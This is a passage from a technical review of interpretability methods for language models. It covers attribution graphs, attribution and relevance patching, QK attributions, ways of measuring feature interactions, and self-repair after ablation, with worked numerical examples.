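Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed meaningfully. If an edge accurately described what a feature contributes, setting the feature to zero should be enough to remove its effect. When they added a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often needed activations much larger than its usual ones. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, even when the features play the role the graph suggests.

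Several factors could explain why an intervention's effect differs from the graph's prediction. Many features in a graph have similar roles, and a supernode may not include all of them. Error nodes can carry part of the same information, and editing features cannot suppress them. Constrained patching leaves out what a feature writes after the chosen range of layers. Later components may also compensate for what the intervention removes.

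Suppose a concept contributes 3.0 to a target, of which 1.0 comes from the chosen feature, 1.2 from similar features and 0.8 from error nodes. Ablating the feature leaves 2.0. To bring the total to zero, we have to multiply the feature's activation by −2, so that it contributes −2.0. The acronym prompt is consistent with this explanation. The supernode for A in second place, which needed a factor of −5, contained one feature, while the supernode for D in first place contained six.

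The graph's prediction can still be right in such a case, because the ablation lowers the target by 1.0, which matches the edge's weight. But strong steering is a poor test of that number. Going from 1 to −2 changes the activation three times as much as ablation does, so the quadratic part of the error is nine times as large. A feature's activation also can't be negative in normal use, so the model has never processed such a value. Suppressing the expected token with a factor of −5 shows that the feature's direction affects the token, but not how much the feature contributed on the original prompt.

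### Attribution patching

Researchers faced the same prediction problem before attribution graphs existed. Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, but it needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the large language model Chinchilla 70B on one 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying each change in activation by the ordinary gradient.

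Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which this estimate misses important components.

An attention weight near 0 or 1 is saturated, meaning it hardly responds to small changes in its score. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with scores 6 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.0025. Patching the score to −2 lowers the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02. One solution is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

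Gradient-based estimates can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component may raise the output directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.8 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the component seems irrelevant. One fix is to block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the estimate, and average the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0, so the average is no longer zero. This requires an extra backward pass for each layer. Like the unsigned influence score, the average makes components harder to overlook but no longer estimates their net effect.

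Even with these corrections, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to choose candidates, which they then check with activation patching. Attribution graphs also seem suited to choosing candidates for such checks.

A more general approach averages gradients along the path between the two activations, as integrated gradients does. With enough steps, this gives a single component's exact effect when the function is smooth. Zhang and Wang instead add the quadratic term from the Taylor expansion, either once or in several smaller steps, and compare the methods on individual attention heads. They measure the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects.

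Attribution patching had an error of 18.1% in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task illustrated by the Alice and Bob prompt in the second section. One quadratic correction reduced the error to 12.0% and five steps reduced it to 3.0%, compared with 3.3% for integrated gradients with ten steps. In Pythia-410M, another small model, one correction increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, the same kind of overshoot as in the normalization example, but five steps reduced it to 18.0%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama 3.1 8B. One quadratic correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

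Curvature doesn't seem to explain every error, however. On prompts that ask for facts, the error in Gemma 2 2B fell only from 51.7% to 40.7% with five quadratic steps and to 40.6% with integrated gradients. Two other small models showed the same pattern, with the two methods almost equal and far from the measured effect. If the methods had taken too few steps, they would probably have been wrong by different amounts, so their agreement suggests some other mismatch between what they estimate and what the patching experiment measures.

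Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function is almost no help in predicting the error. Its correlation with the curvature of the whole downstream network was 0.04, and using it as a correction gave errors above 750%. A nonlinearity several layers later can therefore make a prediction inaccurate even if the patched component behaves linearly.

To detect such cases, they divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the linear estimate. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. In GPT-2, the ratio flagged a head in layer 4 that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. A low ratio does not guarantee an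 accurate estimate. In the normalization example, the ratio is 0.077/0.48 = 0.16, which is below the 0.3 threshold. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.48, but the actual change is zero.

Reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one model, GR00T N1.7, their results had a Pearson correlation of 0.946. In another, π0.5, attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. It also predicted the largest positive effect for a type of instruction change whose real effect was negative.

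### Why freezing can predict better than the true gradient

*RelP* modifies attribution patching by replacing the ordinary gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which holds certain quantities constant in the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but a modified backward pass. This resembles the local replacement model, except that *RelP* keeps the original MLPs.

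The main test used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. *RelP* measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the true effects of patching. The table gives the Pearson correlations for four of the eight models, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Component | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2-7B |
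|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.471 → 0.622 |
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

The best-known comparison, 0.006 against 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, is the most extreme of the 24. But the improvement is broad, and only the result for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small got slightly worse. The largest model tested, Qwen2-7B, improved on all three measures but still scored well below the other models. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, relevance patching found feature circuits for subject–verb agreement that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and it used much less compute.

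These correlations don't show that freezing would raise the 0.72 for attribution graphs. They concern the effects of whole components on a difference between two logits, whereas the 0.72 concerns the effects of single features on one another. A Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true effects could still have a correlation of 1.

A deliberately altered gradient predicts the effects of interventions better than the true gradient does. *RelP* attributes this to noise in the gradients of deep networks and to its rules, which preserve the total attribution. A simpler explanation is that the true gradient describes infinitesimal changes, while patching makes large ones.

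For example, GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −1 the output is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08. Raising x to 0 raises the output by 0.16, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.08. *RelP* holds Φ(x) at 0.16 and predicts a rise of 0.16. This is exact because the frozen factor is the slope of the line from the starting point to the origin, and setting x to 0 moves the point to the origin. If we patch x to 1 instead, the output rises by 1.00. The frozen estimate of 0.32 is much too small but has the right sign, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.17.

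A similar argument applies to the products in newer MLPs. Suppose two factors, 2 and 3, both depend entirely on the same source. Removing that source lowers their product from 6 to 0. The gradient counts the loss twice, once through each factor, so it predicts a fall of 12. *RelP* halves the gradient and predicts the correct fall of 6.

For normalization, whether freezing the denominator predicts better than the true gradient depends on the intervention. If we replace the whole vector (3, 4) with (5, 0), f stays at 2. Both vectors have length 5, so freezing the denominator correctly predicts no change, while the true gradient predicts a rise of 0.80. If we instead set only the second coordinate to zero, the length falls to 3. Freezing the denominator then predicts a fall of 0.80, which is further from the truth than the gradient's predicted rise of 0.48. Swapping the residual stream between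 two similar prompts is closer to the first case, because the lengths are probably similar. This may be why relevance patching improves so much there.

Freezing a denominator is therefore safer when ablating one small feature than when multiplying a whole supernode by −5.

The same results don't support freezing attention patterns, because *RelP* did not use relevance propagation's rule for freezing them in these experiments. The ordinary gradient isn't a good alternative either. In the saturated head from earlier, the attention weight falls by 0.88, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02 and a frozen pattern predicts no change. Predicting the fall requires recomputing the attention weights after the intervention.

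## What happens when features act only in combination?

Suppose two features, each with activation 1, feed a target through weights of 1. If their combined input is above the target's threshold, the target passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. (The small worked examples in this section use invented numbers.)

| Sources on | Output at threshold 1.5 | Output at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
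| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

At a threshold of 1.5, the target needs both sources, so ablating one lowers its output by 2. At a threshold of 0.5, either source is enough to turn the target on, so ablating one lowers its output by only 1. An attribution graph shows the same two edges in both cases, each with a value of 1. These edges correctly describe the target's input, but the effect of ablating a source also depends on the threshold.

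For a single gate, the threshold is the missing information. The input of 2 exceeds the threshold by 0.5 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second. Ablating a set of sources turns the target off if their edges add up to at least this margin. The thresholds are trained parameters of the dictionary, so a graph could display each node's margin with almost no extra computation. Joint effects are harder to read when they pass through several gates, or when the model multiplies two quantities.

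### Sharing credit for a product

Take the product xy at x = y = 1, with a baseline of zero. The table compares three ways of assigning credit.

| Rule | Credit to x | Credit to y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Freeze x, then gradient times activation | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either x or y lowers the product of x and y from 1 to 0. The two effects add up to 2, so attributions that add up to the output of 1 can't predict both correctly. Gradient times activation predicts both effects correctly, because a product is linear in each factor, but its attributions add up to twice the output. Shapley values add up to the output but predict only half the effect of each removal. Freezing x gives the right prediction for removing y but wrongly implies that removing x would change nothing.

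Attribution graphs follow the third rule at every attention head. They freeze the attention weight and give all the credit to the copied information.

### When attention makes the decision

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt from the second section, the graph showed that the model copied the earlier "Sally" but not why it attended there. This is an example of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came next. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier methods could explain why small attention-only models attend where they do, so the graphs are a step backward in this respect.

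They found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They investigated manually and found three "correct answer" features, which interventions showed to be crucial. They call the graphs essentially useless for prompts like these, where the important computation happens in attention.

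### Crediting pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with QK attributions, which explain a head's attention score before the softmax turns it into a weight. The score for a query position q and a key position k is

S = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Sparse autoencoders split each vector into features, a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

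S = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (vᵢᵀ W v′ⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error,

where aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and decoder vector of a query-side feature, and a′ⱼ and v′ⱼ are those of a key-side feature. The terms add up exactly to the score. Each one belongs to a pair of features, so there is no need to divide its credit between them.

A score can be the sum of several such products, each of which requires both of its features. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features at the query interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also interacted across the two positions, but interactions between the two pairs were weak. With invented numbers, the first pair might contribute 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 and the second 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6,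 for a score of 4.6.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most to the relevant edges. They scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads used them as keys, leaving the information the heads copied unchanged. Removing the features stopped the induction, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This is direct evidence for the step the original graph left out.

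In the multiple-choice case, the heads generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C, and they report that the results support the mechanism. However, error nodes hid most of the earlier computation that identified 1945 as correct.

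QK attributions also help when the graph shows nearly the same source for opposite answers. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" strongly activate the features that decide the answer, which represent a plausible property for "yellow" and a discordant statement for "red". The two cases differ in which attention heads carry the information. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, the pair banana–yellow raises the attention score and banana–red lowers it. Discordance heads do the reverse. Adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one at the query shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

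Inhibiting one side of a query-key pair sometimes has a larger effect than inhibiting the other. When the French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand". Inhibiting "opposite" features at the query made it predict synonyms such as "faible" instead, while inhibiting "adjective" features at the key had a smaller effect. If the attention score were a single product, removing either factor would have removed all of it. The asymmetry may mean that the "opposite" features also interact with other key features.

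### What QK attributions leave out

A QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Suppose "Sue" has a score of 4.6 and its only competitor has 4.0. "Sue" then gets an attention weight of 0.65, and removing the 3.0 term from its score lowers the weight to 0.08. But if a query feature contributed 3.0 to both scores, removing it would leave the weights unchanged, even though its terms were the largest in the list. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

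*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by explaining the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++, extends the one in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). ACC++ uses a singular value decomposition to split the head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. The candidate causes are the parts of each earlier component's output that lie along these directions. ACC++ ranks these parts by integrated gradients on the true attention weight, then removes them one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

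On indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the average traced circuit from the earlier method's 7,086 edges to 215. It needs no trained replacement model. But the candidates are directions in a head's weights rather than trained features, and only 31% of those in Gemma passed an automated interpretability test, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small. The stopping rule also guarantees only that the removals would change the head's attention, not that they would change the model's answer.

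Another problem is the number of pairs. If 235 features are active at each position, as in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one head has about 55,000 feature pairs for a single query position and key position. A ten-token prompt has 55 such position pairs, so the total is about three million feature pairs per head. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number of pairs to examine.

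- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for low-dimensional subspaces instead of individual pairs. It isolates how queries and keys vary together because they match on a chosen variable, such as a semantic category. The researcher therefore has to specify the variable in advance.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that most attention links disappear. Across ten pruned attribution graphs, its sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query position pairs than GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution score, and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting graphs explain the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original.
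- Neuronpedia, a website with tools for exploring features, offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for sparse attention units. Each node lists the query–key feature pairs that contribute most to it.

Even correct attributions for one prompt may not reveal the general rule. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". As expected, QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with one for the three-digit ending. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that the individual attributions had not suggested.

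### The cost in linearity

QK attributions are useful in a graph only if researchers know which heads carry each edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can combine too many routes through attention heads to list one by one. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer. The part that head h carries from source s to target t is

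aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · attention_h(pₛ, pₜ),

where O_h V_h is the head's map from its input to its output, and pₛ and pₜ are the token positions.

The original MLPs then lie between features again, so attributions through them rely on ordinary gradients and no longer add up exactly. Kamath and colleagues warn that these attributions may be uninterpretable or apply only to the one prompt. They considered replacing the attention layers with sparse features while keeping the transcoders, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. Their graphs therefore explain attention better than the original graphs do, but explain MLPs less exactly.

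### How a conjunction becomes a node

The banana example depends on a match between two concepts, which a single transcoder feature cannot detect in one step. Suppose a feature reads a fruit and a color and should turn on for yellow bananas and red strawberries. Its preactivation is a contribution from the fruit plus a contribution from the color plus a constant, so

h(banana, yellow) + h(strawberry, red) = h(banana, red) + h(strawberry, yellow).

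If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one term on the right must be too, so the feature will also turn on for a red banana or a yellow strawberry. An attention score doesn't have this restriction, because it can give a positive weight to each matching pair and none to the others.

Ameisen and colleagues call this restriction the parallelogram constraint and use it to explain how the model adds numbers. A feature that reads two digits and turns on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also turn on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". A feature can still represent "the sum is at least 5" by adding the two digits and applying a threshold.

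The model therefore needs an intermediate step to find the last digit of 36 + 59. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a lookup feature for that combination, which then activates features for sums ending in 5. Both steps fit the opening example. If each input is 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the lookup feature turns on only when both digits are present. With a threshold of 0.5, a "sum ends in 5" feature turns on when any one of its lookup features is active, such as the one for 6 + 9 or 7 + 8. The graph shows the conjunction as a node, but the two edges into that node don't show that it needs both inputs.

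The best evidence for this conjunction comes from plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. The plots show exactly when each feature turns on within that limited set. The interventions are less decisive. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features for either number by reversing their sign, the lookup feature weakened. But reversing one of two inputs changes their sum from 1 + 1 to 1 − 1, which turns the target off whether it needs only one input (a threshold of 0.5) or both (a threshold of 1.5). Setting the input to zero would distinguish these cases, because the sum would be 1 and the target would turn off only if it needed both.

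Whether the original model needs lookup features depends on its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the constraint to the architecture their models share with the transcoder, in which each neuron applies a nonlinearity to a sum. Many other models use neurons that multiply two functions of the input. If s is the sum of two digits, the product max(0, s − 4) · (6 − s) is positive only when s is 5, so one such neuron could detect a sum of 5 directly. A transcoder trained on that model would have to spread the computation over several features, and its graph would show an intermediate step that the original model doesn't take.

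### Measuring interactions

If no node represents a conjunction, researchers have to measure it. The idea of measuring interactions is much older than neural networks. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) traces it to the analysis of variance, which separates each variable's main effect from the interactions between variables.

*Pairwise ablation* is the most direct method. With F as the output, the interaction between features i and j is

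F(all) − F(without i) − F(without j) + F(without both).

In the opening example, this is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 at the threshold of 1.5, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 at 0.5. A negative value means either feature can partly replace the other. For 55 nodes, the size of one pruned acronym graph, the method requires 55 single ablations and 1,485 double ones. The method can miss interactions among larger groups. For example, if any one of three features is enough for the full output, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so all the pairwise interactions are zero.

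*Integrated Hessians*, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, apply integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the credit of feature i, and the second divides that credit among all the features. For two different features with a baseline of zero, the interaction is

Γᵢⱼ = xᵢ xⱼ ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (αβx) dα dβ.

A plain second derivative can vanish where the output has saturated, and averaging along the path reduces this problem. The entries for all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to the change in output. For the product xy, all four entries are ¼, so half the credit goes to the interaction (Γₓᵧ and Γᵧₓ) and half to the individual factors, even though neither factor has any effect alone.

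The method requires a function that is twice differentiable along the path, which excludes the gates in an attribution graph. At the threshold of 1.5, the target jumps from 0 to 1.5 partway along the path and then rises in a straight line. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated Hessians would give an interaction of zero even though both features are necessary. *SmoothHess* (2023) handles ReLU networks by averaging the function over random changes to the input before taking second derivatives. The result depends on the size of those changes, and if they are too small to reach the threshold, the method misses the interaction. Time and memory also grow with the square of the number of inputs.

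*Shapley interaction indices* average the joint effect of a group of features over many combinations of the other features. The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies its axioms, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that extending those axioms to interactions no longer gives a unique answer. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) compares the proposed definitions. These definitions give different scores even when the output is simply 1 if three features are all on and 0 otherwise, and only single features and pairs can receive scores.

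| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index doesn't require the scores to add up to the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) adds that requirement, along with a rule for distributing the effects of larger groups. *Faith-Shap* instead uses the scores that best approximate the output over all combinations. Here, that gives each feature a negative score, even though no feature ever lowers the output. An exact calculation takes one run per combination, about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ for 55 features, so researchers sample combinations instead.

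The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs and integrated Hessians can differ even without sampling error, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the first as a sampling approximation of the second. For the function xy, the Shapley–Taylor index assigns the whole product to the pair, while integrated Hessians assign only half of it to the pair.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify joint effects by type instead of measuring their size. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums independent contributions. (By this definition, the target with a threshold of 0.5 is an ADDER gate, because a second source still adds to its output.) They distinguish the types with two kinds of activation patching. *Noising* starts from the normal run and replaces one activation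 with its value from a run on a corrupted prompt. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores one normal activation.

| Gate | Output with both inputs, one, none | Noising finds the inputs | Denoising finds the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| ADDER | 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |

An edge found only by noising is therefore an AND edge, one found only by denoising is an OR edge, and one found by both is an ADDER edge. Testing 55 features both ways takes about 110 runs. Denoising also detects the three interchangeable features that pairwise ablation missed, because restoring any one of them restores the output. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) later used the same classification to study how fine-tuning changes circuits.

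The scheme also explains why gradient-based methods can miss the inputs to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues build such a gate from the third section's function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of two inputs. When both inputs are 1, gradients and attribution graphs give neither any credit. A search that removes edges one at a time, without restoring them, finds one of the two inputs, but which one depends on the search order.

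Chen and colleagues checked the classification on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. AND gates mostly joined attention heads with different roles, while OR gates mostly joined those with the same role. The nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs, so the proportions may differ for sparse features.

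The labels depend on how many edges the researcher keeps from each kind of patching. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits the same size to limit this. The scheme also has no category for a gate that responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. Changing one input changes the gate's output whether the other input is on or off, so both methods find the edges and the scheme labels the gate an ADDER. Removing both inputs together would reveal the mistake, because the output would return to its original value.

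| Method | Cost for n features | What it detects | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ablation | n + n(n − 1)/2 runs | Size and sign of each pair's joint effect | Three or more interchangeable features |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives for n² pairs at many points | Smooth interactions between pairs | Jumps at gates |
| Shapley interaction indices | 2ⁿ runs, or sampling | Joint effects averaged over combinations | Values depend on the chosen axioms |
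| Noising and denoising | About 2n runs | Whether inputs act as AND, OR or ADDER | Gates that need exactly one input |
| QK attributions | Up to n² terms per head and position pair | Feature pairs that raise or lower an attention score | Competition between positions |

Noising and denoising look like the best first test for an attribution graph, followed by pairwise ablation of only the features they pick out. Both steps can run in the original model, so they don't rely on the transcoder's gates. But the choice of corrupted prompt affects the result. For example, if the corrupted prompt also contains a number ending in 6, patching can't show that the lookup feature for 6 + 9 depends on that digit.

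## Why can removing a strongly attributed feature change little?

An attribution graph may show that a feature adds 3 to a logit even though removing that feature from the original model lowers the logit by only 1. Both numbers can be correct because they measure different effects.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Let z be a feature's activation on the prompt and z′ its activation after an intervention. Let m stand for the normal activations of all the other components between the feature and the logit, and m′ for their activations once they have responded to the intervention. With Y as the logit, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply three standard definitions from causal inference to language models:

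- *Total effect:* Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m). The feature changes and everything else responds.
- *Direct effect:* Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m). The feature changes and everything else keeps its normal value.
- *Indirect effect:* Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m). The feature keeps its normal value and everything else changes as if it had responded.

In the opening example, removing the feature subtracts its contribution of 3 from the logit, but a later component responds by adding 2. The direct effect is −3, the indirect effect is +2 and the total effect is −1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only because the logit is a sum. If Y were the product z · m, and both factors fell from 1 to 0, all three effects would be −1. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.)

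A feature's edge to the logit equals the direct effect of removing it, with the sign reversed, if we count paths through the frozen attention heads as direct. McGrath and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature on an earlier word has no direct effect because its contribution must pass through an attention head to reach the last position.

Removing the feature can raise the later component's contribution by 2 in two ways. The component may have been subtracting 2 in the normal run and stop once the feature is gone, which is called erasure. Or it may have been contributing nothing and start to add 2, which is a true backup.

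| Run | Feature | Later component | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Erasure, feature removed | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup, normal run | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Backup, feature removed | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Removing the feature lowers the logit by 1 in both cases, but a graph can represent only the erasure. If the later component is an active feature, the graph has a path through it worth −2, and the signed path sum of 3 − 2 correctly predicts a loss of 1. The backup contributes nothing in the normal run, so the path sum is 3, which wrongly predicts a loss of 3. How badly compensation undermines a graph therefore depends on which kind occurs in real models.

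### The discovery of self-repair

Researchers first noticed the problem in GPT-2 small, on prompts like the Alice and Bob example in the second section. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the model's answers to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. They then replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference between two logits, fell by only 5%.

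Other heads had taken over the name movers' role. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct influence after the knockout and named them backup name movers. Four closely resembled the name movers even before the knockout. The other four were more varied, and two of them copied both names equally.

The same circuit also contains erasure, in which two "negative" heads lower the logit of the right name in the normal run and lower it less once the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this circuit to those two heads, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

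McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much every later layer added directly to the logit of the most likely token. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

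*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 after ablation, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

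Some of this repair needs no other head or MLP. If S is the final normalization denominator before the ablation and S′ the one after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ablation shrinks the denominator so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Removing the head scales up the contribution of everything else in the residual stream by 2%, which recovers 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Ablating a head that contributes strongly tends to shrink the denominator, probably because the head's output points the same way as much of the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, this was tested on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The denominator shrank on 91% of those tokens when the head's output was replaced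 with output from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after capping each token's share between 0 and 100%. They treat the figure as a rough indication, and they also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1.0 and self-repair restores 0.6, including 0.3 from normalization, then normalization makes up for 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

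MLP neurons and later heads supply the rest of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons were erasing some of the head's output in the normal run. Which neurons did the repair also varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

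### Why later components compensate

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would encourage robustness in the same way.

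According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces whatever error remains. A later head would then do a job only if no earlier head had done it. As evidence, when Rushing and Nanda fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. Some heads also write less when their own output is added to their input. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads, so the hypothesis applies to some tasks at most.

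Two papers from 2026 suggest that much of the compensation already happens in the normal run. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining and visible after 21%, so the model learned it. In these models, ablating a layer also removes the output that triggers the next layer's correction. The pattern can't explain the backup heads found in GPT-2, however, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without it.

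Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a more general claim. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and identified one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved each neuron in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on the matching false one, or the reverse. At each step they measured how much various later units contributed to the original verdict. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line,

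E(λ) = own + γλ,

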